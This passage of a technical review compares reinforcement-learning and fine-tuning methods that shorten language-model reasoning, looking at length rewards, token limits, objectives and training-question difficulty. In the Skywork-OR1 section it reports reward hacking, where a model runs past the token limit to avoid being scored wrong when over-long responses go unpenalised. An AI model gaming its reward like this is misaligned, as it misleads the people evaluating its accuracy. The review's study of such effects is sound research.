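When ThinkPrune's developers applied it to the 7B model, it lost no more accuracy than on-policy SFT did. The accuracy gap in the direct comparison may therefore reflect a ThinkPrune run that was weak or had shortened its responses further. The length gap is harder to dismiss, because on-policy SFT's responses were 46% shorter than those of the published 7B ThinkPrune model even though its training limit was looser (3,500 tokens, compared with ThinkPrune's final limit of 2,000). The different training questions might explain part of the length gap.

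Zhao and colleagues suggest that ThinkPrune does worse because GRPO gives a negative advantage to correct responses that run slightly over the limit, while on-policy SFT ignores them. But ignored responses still lose probability when others gain it, so the two methods differ less than this explanation implies. The methods also differ in the KL term, the standard deviation and the division by length, and Zhao and colleagues tested only the last of these on its own. Their comparison is therefore evidence for the simplified objective as a whole, but it doesn't isolate the effect of removing the KL term, the standard deviation or the mean.

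### What makes training fail

The method is simple, but its results can depend on how often the training responses are resampled. In one ablation on the 7B model, the trainer sampled eight responses per question for as many questions as 50 normal steps would use, applied the same filter, and trained on the fixed set for one epoch. It repeated this seven times to match 350 steps of normal training. On MATH-500, responses became only modestly shorter and accuracy fell substantially, while the on-policy version shortened its responses quickly and kept its accuracy.

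The stale data in that experiment was at most about 50 steps old. Many methods that fine-tune on a model's own outputs use much older data and usually lose little accuracy. CRST, for example, lost 1.7 points on the 7B model, though it barely shortened the responses. The size of the drop is therefore surprising. The ablation also covers only one model and one benchmark.

Sampling temperature matters for a related reason. Temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens, and only a temperature of 1 samples from the policy's actual probabilities. At 0.3 and 0.6, the 1.5B model's responses became far too short and its accuracy dropped or collapsed. At 1.2 and 1.5, the loss kept rising and training never converged.

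Sampling at a low temperature is harmful because each round of training narrows the policy, even if the filter accepts every response. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 70% and another 30%. At a temperature of 0.6, it samples the first about 80% of the time. If training fits the model to those samples, the token's probability becomes 80%, and the model samples it 91% of the time in the next round. The recommended set-up isn't fully on-policy either, because its top-p of 0.95 excludes the least likely tokens at each position. That bias is evidently small enough to tolerate over a few hundred steps.

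Dividing by each response's own length was fatal. With $n_i$ in place of $M$, both length and accuracy fell to almost zero after about 250 steps. This is reward collapse, and the formula explains it. When each kept response has a weight of 1 and the trainer divides by its length, the average update is the one that would maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{R}{n}\right]$$

which is the expected reward per token. A 2,000-token solution that is right 90% of the time scores 0.00045, while a 20-token guess that is right 5% of the time scores 0.0025. Training therefore favours the guess.

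GRPO makes the same division without this result, because it subtracts the group mean. If the mean reward is 0.8, the guess has an average advantage of −0.75 before any rescaling. Spread over only 20 tokens, that strongly discourages guessing. The division is therefore harmful only when the mean is not subtracted.

Two other settings had milder effects. Sampling more rollouts per question shortened responses without changing accuracy. A limit of 3,000 tokens shortened responses fastest but slightly reduced accuracy, while a limit of 4,000 gave the best accuracy but used the most training compute. The chosen limit of 3,500 performed about as well as 4,000.

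### Is on-policy data the main driver?

Zhao and colleagues conclude from the stale-data ablation that on-policy data is the main reason both their method and reinforcement learning work, "rather than complex optimization objectives or reward shaping". The ablation shows that their loss needs fresh data, but it doesn't measure how much the objective or the reward contributes, because it doesn't vary either one.

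Fresh data may be necessary for a good result, but it can't explain the differences between ThinkPrune, L1-Max, LASER, and Arora and Zanette's method. All four train on fresh or nearly fresh rollouts, yet on the 1.5B model their accuracy ranges from 56.8% to 59.8% and their response length from 2,268 to 5,811 tokens. O1-Pruner, which trains on responses collected in advance, gives mixed evidence on whether fresh data is necessary. It shortened the 7B model's responses by only 13%, but it shortened the 1.5B model's by 53%, about as much as LASER did, with lower accuracy.

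Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, measured part of the effect of fresh data more directly, although for accuracy rather than length. In the synthetic task, a model filters and transforms a range of integers, then reports a result such as their count or sum. Chaudhry trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and another on correct responses sampled from the original model in a single round. Both used the same 73 questions, which the original model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong.

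| Training method | Responses come from | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.3 |
| Supervised, one round | Original model | 66.9 |
| Supervised, three rounds | Latest model in each round | 70.1 |
| GRPO | Current model at each of 300 steps | 77.8 |

Sampling three times instead of once closed 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap between the supervised method and GRPO, or about 30%. This estimate is rough, since running the same model on a different machine could change its score by up to 2.3 points. The other 70% includes the effects of GRPO's use of wrong answers, a higher learning rate, more rollouts, and sampling 300 times instead of three. Because of that last difference, fresh data may account for more than 30% of the gap. Chaudhry did not test on-policy SFT, which is supervised training with new samples at every step.

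Xiong and colleagues tested a method close to this, RAFT, which samples four responses per question from the current model and trains only on the correct ones. RAFT++ adds GRPO's probability ratio and clipping, which correct for the small gap between the model that produced the responses and the one being updated. They trained without a length reward on a large set of mathematics problems and averaged accuracy over MATH-500, Minerva and OlympiadBench.

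| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

With frequently refreshed data, training on correct answers alone nearly matched GRPO. Xiong and colleagues conclude that selecting samples matters more than designing algorithms, which agrees with the emphasis on data. But RAFT++ scored 3.8 points higher than RAFT on the Qwen model because of its changed objective, which suggests that a better objective can partly make up for slightly stale data. The stale-data ablation of on-policy SFT doesn't appear to have corrected the objective in this way, so it may exaggerate how much the data alone matters.

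### Where correct answers are not enough

Both studies also show a limit to learning only from successes. RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO for the first 100 to 200 iterations, but then its entropy fell, it explored less, and GRPO overtook it. On-policy SFT may avoid this problem by making few updates at a low learning rate.

In Chaudhry's experiment, most of GRPO's gain came on hard questions, for which supervised training had few examples. The question set had equal shares of easy, medium and hard questions, but only 595 of the 7,961 correct responses were to hard ones. On-policy SFT has the same bias towards easy questions, and its length limit strengthens that bias because hard questions tend to need longer solutions.

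This matters less when the goal is to shorten answers. Chaudhry and Xiong and colleagues started from models that had to become much more accurate, while the DeepSeek models could already solve most of the test questions and only needed to use fewer tokens. *OPSD Compresses What RLVR Teaches* (May 2026) offers similar evidence from self-distillation, in which a model learns from token-by-token targets that it generates for its own responses. Training on correct responses alone made answers much shorter and preserved accuracy, while training on incorrect ones alone reduced accuracy. The paper proposes using self-distillation as a final stage, after reinforcement learning has taught the model to reason.

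DLER, which kept the group mean and so also learned from failures, did somewhat better on accuracy. Relative to each team's score for the original 7B model, DLER gained 0.6 points on MATH, 0.2 on AIME 2024 and 1.5 on AMC, while on-policy SFT lost 1.6, 1.4 and 1.0. On the 1.5B model, the two methods shortened AIME responses by almost the same amount, 79% and 78%. But DLER used more than ten times as many rollouts, so its extra accuracy may have come from longer training.

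### What the result means for the claim about objectives

The ThinkPrune comparison gives the claim some support. Both cases used truncation as the reward, and changing the objective made the 7B model's responses 41% shorter in one team's tests and 46% shorter than in the published ThinkPrune results. Changing the reward under a fixed recipe had a smaller effect. When Hou and colleagues trained the 7B model with Kimi's length reward, it reached 75.1% accuracy with 5,650 tokens, while ThinkPrune reached the same accuracy with 4,832, about 15% fewer. Arora and Zanette's penalty at $\alpha = 0.4$ and truncation at 4,000 tokens both gave 75.8% accuracy, with 5,852 and 5,872 tokens respectively.

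These comparisons used different training questions and settings, so the percentages are only a rough guide. The objective that performed best is very simple, so its success doesn't support more elaborate ones such as DRPO or GDPO. It suggests that much of GRPO's complexity is unnecessary for a model that already reasons well.

The emphasis on data also weakens the claim. Zhao and colleagues begin by citing evidence that the objective matters more than the reward, but end by ranking on-policy data above both. They describe their method as reward-free, but its filter applies the truncation reward, and tightening the limit from 3,500 tokens to 3,000 reduced accuracy. They never combined their loss with a different kind of length reward, so we can't tell from their experiments how much that choice would have mattered.

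## Can reasoning get shorter without a length penalty?

On-policy SFT still used length to choose its training examples. The case for the objective would be stronger if a model learned to be brief from a reward that depended only on correctness. Several teams report such training runs, and in some of them adding a length penalty did harm. But nearly all of these runs cap each response at a fixed number of tokens, and a response cut off before its final answer counts as wrong.

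### Plain GRPO with a 16,000-token cap

He et al. designed JustRL (December 2025) to improve accuracy, not to shorten responses. They trained the 1.5B DeepSeek model for 4,380 steps with GRPO, a right-or-wrong reward and the higher clipping limit. The 16,000-token cap left about 15,000 tokens for each response. Average response length during training fell from 7,000–8,000 tokens at the start to 4,000–5,000 by step 1,000, then stayed in that range. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 29.9% to 52.6%.

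The JustRL model's responses also stayed shorter under a larger token limit. In *Batched Contextual Reinforcement*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested both models on five mathematics benchmarks with a limit of 32,768 tokens. The original model averaged about 10,030 tokens and the JustRL model 5,945, a cut of 41%. JustRL therefore shortened responses as a by-product, but by much less than DLER, which cut the same original model's responses by 77%.

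He and colleagues then added the overlong penalty from *DAPO* (2025), which covered the last 4,000 tokens before the limit. Accuracy on AIME 2024 levelled off at 50%, compared with 55% without the penalty, and entropy fell from 1.2–1.4 to 0.5–0.6. In a blog version of the study, they report that both runs finished at 3,500 to 4,500 tokens, though the run with the penalty got there sooner. They think the penalty made the model settle on short responses before it had explored enough.

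That explanation relies on entropy, which isn't always a good guide to accuracy. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) compared two runs with different batch sizes. The runs had nearly identical entropy throughout, but the one with the larger batch size was clearly more accurate on test problems.

GRPO's normalisation may have contributed to the harm. DAPO adds its penalty to the reward of wrong answers as well as correct ones. If all eight rollouts for a question are wrong and one runs to the limit, every advantage is zero without the penalty. With it, the long response has an advantage of −2.65 and the seven shorter ones have +0.38 each, so the model learns to give shorter wrong answers. DAPO's dynamic sampling discards questions that the model always fails, but JustRL keeps them. This could explain why the same penalty helped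 in DAPO and hurt in JustRL, although nobody has tested it.

### The token limit as a hidden penalty

Correctness rewards don't generally shorten responses, though He and colleagues describe the shortening as natural. DeepSeek's R1-Zero wrote longer and longer responses under such a reward. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), plain GRPO shrank responses almost to nothing, while the paper's own method, without its length penalty, made them grow without limit.

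A correctness reward with a token limit is the same as the truncation reward, which Liu, Dong and colleagues call a length penalty when the limit is 4,000 tokens. JustRL's limit is looser but still matters on hard questions. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the original model averaged 15,863 tokens on AIME 2025, more than JustRL allowed in training.

The developers of Skywork-OR1, a family of open reasoning models, tested how much such a limit matters. In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), they write the expected reward for a question as a product:

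$$J = P(n \le \tau) \times P(\text{correct} \mid n \le \tau)$$

A model can therefore get a higher reward by finishing more often within the limit $\tau$, or by being right more often when it does finish. The team trained the 7B DeepSeek model with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, which roughly 40% of its responses exceeded at first. Over the first 100 steps, the reward rose mainly because more responses finished, while accuracy among the finished ones dropped sharply. The model got better at solving problems within the limit only after those steps.

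By the end of this stage, average response length on AIME 2024 had fallen from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400, with similar accuracy, in tests that allowed 32,000 tokens. When the team later raised the length limit in training, both response length and accuracy increased.

They also tried removing the penalty implicit in the length limit. In one version, responses over the limit had an advantage of zero and didn't count towards the group's mean or standard deviation. The share of responses over the limit then rose steadily instead of falling. In another version, these responses had zero advantage but still counted towards the group's statistics, and the result was in between. The loss was averaged over all tokens in the batch, so division by response length can't explain the shortening in the standard run.

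When over-long responses are not penalised, a model that is about to answer wrongly does better by running past the limit than by finishing. As expected, accuracy among finished responses rose while overall accuracy fell, which the Skywork team regard as a form of reward hacking. *Part I* (2025) reports a similar effect on length. With a limit of 20,000 tokens, models wrote longer responses when training ignored the over-long ones.

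JustRL has no such control run, so it isn't clear how much of its shortening came from the limit. Its responses settled far below 15,000 tokens, which suggests something else contributed. Part of the shortening comes from getting more questions right, because correct answers are shorter. On AIME 2024, the original model averages 7,462 tokens when it is right and 14,269 when it is wrong. Raising accuracy from 29.9% to 52.6% with those lengths unchanged would cut the average by about 13%. JustRL also used veRL's default GRPO settings. These probably average the loss over all tokens, which would shorten responses further.

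### A tighter limit, with and without a change to the objective

In *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of a short training context from that of explicit length rewards. They started from DeepScaleR-1.5B, which its developers had already trained with reinforcement learning at limits of 8,000, 16,000 and then 24,000 tokens. Wang and colleagues trained it for up to 500 more steps on the same questions, using plain GRPO with a correctness reward and a 4,000-token limit.

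Responses became 26% shorter and average accuracy rose slightly. The short context alone did about as well as ThinkPrune and LAPO, which learns target lengths from the model's successful solutions. ThinkPrune's reward also works by truncation, which makes its similar result less surprising.

As training continued, accuracy became erratic and declined, and entropy dropped quickly. Wang and colleagues attribute this to truncation, which penalised good reasoning. When they truncated responses of up to 8,000 tokens to 4,000, about 29% of the correct ones no longer counted as correct. Most of these had lost only the boxed answer or the last few steps.

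The proposed remedy, Step-Level Advantage Selection (SAS), changes the objective but not the reward or the limit. It splits each response into steps at blank lines and measures the model's confidence in each step by the average log-probability of its tokens. In correct responses, SAS sets the advantage to zero for the 30% of steps with the lowest confidence, so training doesn't reinforce uncertain digressions. In failed responses, it does the same for the 30% with the highest confidence, so training doesn't penalise steps that were probably sound.

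The table shows averages over five mathematics benchmarks, with a test limit of 8,000 tokens. Wang and colleagues used AIME 2024 to choose which version of the model to keep, so the last column excludes it.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Tokens | Accuracy without AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 52.4 | 5,118 | 57.0 |
| GRPO, 4,000-token limit | 53.6 | 3,775 | 57.3 |
| ThinkPrune | 53.4 | 4,004 | 57.7 |
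| LAPO | 53.3 | 4,127 | 58.0 |
| SAS | 54.5 | 3,407 | 58.2 |

SAS produces shorter, more accurate responses than GRPO with the same limit. Picking the steps at random instead of by confidence produced responses almost as short, at 3,455 tokens, but accuracy was only 53.4%. Selecting steps by confidence therefore improves accuracy, while most of the extra reduction in length comes from simply dropping some steps from the update.

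The short context did more harm outside mathematics. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, plain GRPO shortened responses from 4,860 tokens to 1,515 but lowered accuracy from 35.7% to 32.5%. SAS averaged 2,998 tokens and scored 37.2%.

### Several problems sharing one budget

Yang and colleagues' method, Batched Contextual Reinforcement (BCR), puts three problems in one prompt and gives the model 5,120 tokens to answer them all. A model that writes too much on one problem may not reach the next. They found that models already write less per problem when given several at once, but are also less accurate. On AIME 2025, the JustRL model went from 8,482 tokens per problem to 4,618 when given four problems at once, and its accuracy fell from 40% to 20%.

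They trained two models on groups of three problems and tested them on one problem at a time:

| Model | AIME 2025 (%) | AMC 2023 (%) | Minerva (%) | MATH-500 (%) | Olympiad (%) | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL 1.5B | 40.0 | 85.0 | 43.4 | 91.4 | 62.1 | 5,945 |
| With BCR | 33.3 | 87.5 | 48.5 | 87.6 | 62.9 | 2,628 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 70.0 | 97.5 | 66.2 | 97.0 | 83.3 | 10,802 |
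| With BCR | 83.3 | 100.0 | 68.4 | 97.4 | 85.2 | 8,479 |

The smaller model's responses became 56% shorter, but its accuracy fell on two of the five benchmarks, despite the claim in the abstract that BCR consistently maintains or improves accuracy. The larger model improved on every benchmark and used 22% fewer tokens. The AIME scores are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests a single response per question, so the 13-point gain is four more correct answers.

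BCR has no explicit length term, but its budget works out to about 1,700 tokens per problem, tighter than any limit in the DLER or on-policy SFT experiments. The format reward also discourages long responses. A response can earn 2 points for accuracy and 1 for giving all three answers in the required form. If it runs out of tokens before the third answer, it loses the format point and up to 0.67 points for accuracy, a combined loss of up to 1.67 out of 3.

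Yang and colleagues also tried subtracting an explicit penalty of up to 1 point, in proportion to the tokens used. Training collapsed into very short responses with zero accuracy, even when they raised the weight on accuracy from 2 to 5. At a weight of 5, solving one of the three problems earns 1.67 points, which is more than the maximum penalty. Very short responses that solve nothing were therefore not the best policy under that reward, and the failure came from how training responded to it.

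Hou and colleagues' conclusion that hard limits fundamentally outperform penalties is too general. Their penalty lowers the reward for every token in every response, right or wrong. Arora and Zanette's penalty applies only to correct answers, and in Hou and colleagues' tests on the 7B model it matched truncation at a hard limit.

### Interrupting the model instead of penalising it

A trainer can also stop long reasoning and still let the model answer. Khatri and colleagues do this in ScaleRL, a recipe for training with very large amounts of computing power. At a random point between 10,000 and 12,000 tokens, the trainer inserts a sentence saying that time is up, and the model writes its answer. The response can still earn the full reward, so the interruption discourages long reasoning only if it makes the answer more likely to be wrong.

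To test this choice, Khatri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 16,000 GPU-hours with interruptions and again with a length penalty instead. The penalty applied only to correct responses and grew from 0 at 12,000 tokens to 1 at 14,000. It brought no improvement, and accuracy was heading towards the same final level in both runs, within a margin of 0.02 that they estimated from three repeats of the main recipe.

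The length penalty did no clear harm either, unlike in JustRL. ScaleRL exempts wrong answers from the penalty, drops groups whose rollouts all fail, and normalises over the batch. Any of these could prevent the penalty from training the model to give short wrong answers.

The test gives little support to the idea that the objective is the deciding factor. Going back to GRPO's group normalisation, or replacing ScaleRL's loss with DAPO's, also left the final accuracy within the margin. These changes mostly affected how quickly the model reached that accuracy. In earlier experiments with a simpler recipe, changing the loss did raise the accuracy ceiling, so a choice that matters in a weak recipe may stop mattering once the recipe improves. Khatri and colleagues compared accuracy, not response length, so their test doesn't show which approach gives shorter answers.

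### Does the loss itself favour short answers?

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the loss changes response length even when the reward does not depend on length. Their main argument concerns PPO, which uses an extra network to predict, at each token, the reward that the response will finally earn. If the prediction rises or falls after a token, PPO treats that token as better or worse than expected.

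The reward arrives only at the last token. Let $R$ be the difference between that reward and the network's last prediction, so that it is usually positive for a correct answer and negative for a wrong one. PPO passes $R$ back to earlier tokens and shrinks it by a factor $\lambda$ at each step, so a token $k$ places before the end receives $\lambda^k R$. In a long response these amounts add up to about $R/(1-\lambda)$, whatever the length. PPO then averages over the response's $n$ tokens, which gives a loss of

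$$L \approx -\frac{R}{n\,(1-\lambda)}$$

At the common setting of $\lambda = 0.95$, a wrong answer with $R = -0.5$ has a loss of 0.01 at 1,000 tokens and 0.001 at 10,000. A correct answer with $R = 1$ has a loss of −0.02 at 1,000 tokens and −0.002 at 10,000. Training lowers the loss, so Fatemi and colleagues conclude that PPO lengthens wrong answers and shortens correct ones.

If $\lambda$ is 1, every token receives the full $R$. The total then grows with length, cancelling the division by $n$, so the preference disappears. But errors in the network's predictions also add up over the response and make training unstable, so the paper recommends keeping $\lambda$ below 1.

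The argument has two gaps. First, it treats changes in the prediction before the last token as negligible, but the main term shrinks as responses get longer and the theorem's bound on the effect of these changes doesn't. For a 10,000-token response with $R = 1$, the theorem guarantees the sign of the loss only if the prediction moves by less than about 0.0001 per token. Second, the argument compares values of the loss, whereas training follows its gradient. With $\lambda$ at 0.95, a token 100 places before the end receives only 0.6% of $R$, so for most of the response, the outcome affects training only through the prediction network.

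Their experiment on unsolvable problems is more convincing. They trained the 1.5B DeepSeek model with PPO on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so every answer earned a reward of −0.5. Responses grew longer as the loss fell. A constant reward can't have favoured long responses, so the growth must have come from the update. The correlation between length and loss proves little by itself, because the formula makes the loss shrink whenever responses grow, whatever the cause.

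With GRPO, the model soon wrote responses of fewer than 80 tokens to such problems. Every advantage was zero, so only the KL term remained, and Fatemi and colleagues suggest that short responses incur a smaller KL penalty. The two objectives thus pushed length in opposite directions when the reward favoured neither longer nor shorter responses.

To make models concise, they propose a second phase of PPO on problems that the model sometimes solves. They used just eight, from the hardest level of the MATH training set:

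| Model | MATH-500 (%) | AIME 2024 (%) | AMC 2023 (%) | MMLU-STEM (%) | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B original | 84.2 | 32.5 | 70.6 | 40.6 | 6,848 |
| 1.5B after PPO | 81.0 | 30.0 | 69.4 | 53.1 | 3,119 |
| 7B original | 92.9 | 53.3 | 89.4 | 50.7 | 5,249 |
| 7B after PPO | 90.3 | 51.7 | 88.1 | 58.1 | 3,149 |

Cutting length by 54% and 40% with eight problems is remarkable. Fatemi and colleagues say accuracy was preserved, but all six mathematics scores fell, by 1.2 to 3.2 points. The average rose only because of MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Some of that gain may have come from the model learning to put its answer in a box, which the reward required.

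The same requirement implicitly penalises length. A wrong boxed answer earned −0.5 and a response with no boxed answer earned −1, so a response that reached the length limit before boxing an answer scored lower than a wrong one. The table compares each model before and after training, so it can't separate the effect of this incentive from that of the loss.

Fatemi and colleagues advise against penalising each token, because a model may learn to stop before it has solved the problem. Yang and colleagues later saw this failure with their explicit penalty.

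### Which runs isolate the objective?

| Comparison | Incentive to be brief | What differs between the runs |
|---|---|---|
| JustRL, before and after training | 16,000-token cap | Everything in the recipe |
| JustRL, with and without the penalty | The cap in both, plus the penalty in one | Reward |
| Skywork-OR1, over-long responses counted or ignored | 8,000-token limit, weakened or removed in some runs | How the limit affects the update |
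| GRPO with a 4,000-token limit, compared with DeepScaleR | Tighter limit | Mainly the limit |
| SAS, compared with GRPO | Same 4,000-token limit | Objective |
| BCR, before and after training | Shared 5,120-token budget | Prompt format and budget |
| ScaleRL, interruption or penalty | Interruption in one, penalty in the other | Length control |
| PPO on unsolved problems | None until a response runs out of room | Objective alone can explain the growth |
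| PPO on eight solvable problems | Extra penalty for having no boxed answer | Everything in the recipe |

Only SAS and the runs on unsolved problems isolate the effect of the objective. The runs on unsolved problems show that an update can change response length without any contribution from the reward, but PPO made the responses longer, and GRPO's short responses solved none of the problems.

SAS shows a useful effect, but only on one model. Wang and colleagues started every run from DeepScaleR and used the same training questions, so the effects of the token limit and the objective can be roughly compared. Training with the 4,000-token limit cut 1,343 tokens per response, and changing the objective under that limit cut another 368. Some of the first reduction may come from the extra training, but the hidden length penalty probably caused most of the shortening.

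## What does one shared protocol show about data, reward and optimisation?

When two papers on efficient reasoning disagree, their data, rewards and settings usually all differ. In *The Art of Efficient Reasoning*, Wu and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by using a single set-up for experiments that took about 200,000 GPU-hours.

They trained the 1.5B DeepSeek model with GRPO on DeepScaleR questions. The trainer stops a response at the rollout limit, $L_R$, and a correct response earns a reward only if it is no longer than the target, $L_T$. In the main settings, the target was 4,000 tokens and the rollout limit was either 16,000 or 4,000.

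The team tested each model with token budgets from 2,000 to 32,000. They sampled eight responses per problem and reported average accuracy (Mean@8) and Pass@8. The tests covered five mathematics benchmarks and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Brevity learned on mathematics carried over to the programming problems.

### Length adapts before accuracy recovers

Training went through two stages. In the first, length adaptation, responses shortened quickly until they fitted the target. In the second, reasoning refinement, length levelled off and training mostly improved accuracy. Wu and colleagues say the stages came in this order because a model can meet a length limit much more easily than it can improve its accuracy.

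When Liu, Zhou and colleagues trained with Arora and Zanette's penalty, training accuracy fell at first while the total reward rose. The Skywork-OR1 and DLER runs followed a similar pattern, with accuracy recovering only after about 100 steps.

Which method looks better can therefore depend on when training stops. A method that looks harmful after 100 steps may only be at the bottom of the dip, and one that adapts more slowly may look better because it has not reached the dip yet. Arora and Zanette's original runs lasted only 100 steps, so longer training might have recovered some of the lost accuracy.

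### The best reward depends on the test budget

Wu and colleagues compared truncation with the rewards from *Kimi k1.5*, LASER and LASER-DE, all under GRPO. Kimi's reward did best when the test allowed 2,000 tokens. At 32,000 tokens, accuracy with Kimi's reward stagnated or collapsed, while accuracy with truncation recovered more evenly across budgets.

With a budget of 2,000 tokens, an unfinished response counts as wrong, so a model can raise its score a lot just by finishing in time. With 32,000, nearly every response finishes, and the score depends on whether the reasoning was sound. Wu and colleagues warn that a model trained to be short can do well at low budgets and then gain little from a larger one, while the original model gains a lot. A team that tested only at 2,000 tokens would have chosen Kimi's reward without seeing the damage that appears at 32,000.

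GRPO's normalisation probably contributes to that damage. Suppose four correct responses have 1,000, 1,200, 1,400 and 1,600 tokens. Under truncation at 4,000 tokens, all four earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from the group. With $\alpha$ at 0.4, Kimi's reward gives them 1.20, 1.07, 0.93 and 0.80, which GRPO turns into advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training therefore still favours shorter responses just as strongly, even though all four are already well within the target. Wu and colleagues didn't test Kimi's reward without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so their ranking of rewards may hold only for GRPO.

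A small experiment on Qwen3-0.6B had a similar result. The length target tracked the 90th percentile of the lengths of correct rollouts, so it fell as responses shortened, and about a tenth of correct answers always counted as failures. Compared with fixed limits, this gave shorter responses and higher accuracy at a 4,000-token budget, but accuracy at 32,000 tokens was about the same or worse. The KL divergence also had many spikes, a sign of unstable training.

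Wu and colleagues chose truncation for the rest of their experiments. The LASER paper had reached the opposite conclusion after truncation lowered the same 1.5B model's accuracy. In its truncation runs, more than 45% of training responses hit the length limit at first, and more than 10% still did after 200 steps. The model may not have finished adapting to the limit, in which case its accuracy was measured near its lowest point.

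### Which failures should count?

When the rollout limit is higher than the target, a response can receive zero reward because it is wrong or because it is correct but too long. Wu and colleagues masked some of these failures, leaving them out of the update, to test which ones the model should learn from.

Suppose the target is 4,000 tokens and a group contains a correct response of 3,000 tokens, a correct one of 7,000, a wrong one of 3,000 and a wrong one of 9,000. Only the first earns a reward. Masking changes what the model can learn from the comparison:

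| Rollouts left out | Failures that remain | What separates success from failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | Long correct, short wrong, long wrong | Correctness and length |
| Long correct | Short wrong, long wrong | Correctness |
| Short wrong | Long correct, long wrong | Length |
| Both wrong ones | Long correct | Length |

In the last two rows, every short response that remains is correct, so the model can learn to associate brevity with correctness, and nothing in the update discourages short wrong answers. Including short wrong responses helps correct this because they receive no reward despite being short.

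Masking the long correct responses gave higher accuracy and slightly longer outputs. This supports Zhao and colleagues' explanation that ThinkPrune's results were weaker because GRPO penalises correct answers for exceeding the limit. Masking only correct responses also avoids the reward hacking that the Skywork team saw when they ignored all over-long responses, because a long wrong answer still counts as a failure.

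The trainer can apply this mask only if it lets responses run past the target, because it can't check whether a response cut off there would have been correct. These longer responses make each training step take more compute. Wu and colleagues found a better trade-off between accuracy and length when they set the rollout limit equal to the target. They say this avoids a "length trap".

Setting the two limits equal doesn't change which responses earn a reward. A correct answer of 7,000 tokens gets zero whether the trainer cuts it off at 4,000 or lets it finish and then rejects it. But with a 16,000-token rollout limit, GRPO lowers the probability of the whole solution, including the steps that reached the right answer, while with a 4,000-token limit it lowers the probability of only the first 4,000 tokens. Successful rollouts are still shorter than failed ones on average, so the model still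 learns to be brief.

For instruction-tuned models, which already write fairly short responses, the team recommends a target slightly below the rollout limit so that training still mildly discourages long responses.

### Easy questions work and hard ones alone do not

The choice of training questions had the largest effect. Wu and colleagues divided DeepScaleR into questions the model usually solved and questions it rarely solved, and trained on each part separately. When they trained only on the hard part, responses shortened at first, but accuracy on benchmarks such as AIME 2025 and OlympiadBench then fluctuated sharply or collapsed. Training only on the easy part worked as well as training on the full set, even when tested on AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench, which are much harder than the training questions.

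One example of the collapse is a problem that asks for the area, to the nearest integer, of the region within distance 1 of a line segment of length 5. The model trained on easy questions got 10 + π and answered 13. The model trained on hard questions treated the region as a single disc of radius 1 and answered 3, and it had also stopped double-checking its work.

Wu and colleagues blame sparse rewards. On a hard question, few rollouts are both correct and short enough, so the model gets a weak signal about correctness and overfits to length. They add that group normalisation makes this worse. The one success in a group with rewards 1, 0, 0, 0 has an advantage of +1.73, while each success in a group with rewards 1, 1, 1, 0 has only +0.58. A lucky short success on a hard question therefore gets three times the weight of a routine success on an easy one.

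That ratio would be the same without dividing by the standard deviation, since the advantages would be 0.75 and 0.25. The imbalance between these two groups comes from subtracting the mean. On-policy SFT doesn't subtract the mean, so it would give all four successes the same weight.

DLER addressed the same shortage of rewards with batch normalisation and dynamic sampling, while Wu and colleagues chose easier questions. The two remedies may be partly interchangeable, but neither study tested whether a different objective could make training on hard questions succeed.

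With some rewards, training on hard questions lengthens responses. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained models on one question at a time and examined which internal features became stronger. Hard questions strengthened features linked to wordy connecting phrases, and responses grew longer. Easy questions strengthened features linked to short calculations and direct answers. Wu and colleagues saw a collapse to short answers on hard questions instead, possibly because a long response to a hard question earns no reward under truncation.

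*Shorter but not Worse* (Bounhar, Abdine et al., 2025) offers separate evidence that easy questions encourage brevity. Many training pipelines discard questions that the model nearly always solves, which leaves mostly questions that need long solutions. Bounhar and colleagues removed only questions that the model solved in all 16 rollouts, and gave extra weight to moderately easy ones. They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking using GRPO with a correctness reward and a limit of about 16,000 tokens, then continued training on harder questions. The tests allowed 42,000 tokens.

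| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | AIME 2025 (%) | AIME 2025 tokens | Average tokens, six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.3 | 21,090 | 11,491 |
| After the mostly easy stage | 60.0 | 10,604 | 6,270 |
| After the harder stage | 70.0 | 9,368 | 5,712 |

Responses became half as long overall. Average accuracy rose by 6.8 points, but all of that gain came from Omni-MATH-Hard, where the original model scored only 4.6%. On the other five benchmarks, training on easy questions lowered average accuracy from 73.1% to 69.6%, and training on harder questions then raised it to 72.8% without making responses longer again.

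The experiment doesn't show how much of the shortening came from the easy questions, because the token limit also acted as a hidden length penalty. The limit was below the original model's average response length on AIME 2025, and more than 15% of training responses reached it at first. Bounhar and colleagues report no run that kept this limit but removed the easy questions.

### More rollouts per question

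Sampling more rollouts also makes rewards less sparse. If each response to a question has a 5% chance of being both correct and short enough, a group of eight contains at least one success 34% of the time, and a group of 32 does 81% of the time.

Wu and colleagues compared different group sizes, including 8 and 32, under both rollout limits. Larger groups clearly raised average accuracy on AMC and MATH-500, but made little difference on AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench. Pass@8 barely changed, so more rollouts evidently made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve, without helping it solve new ones. The team recommends 24 rollouts per question.

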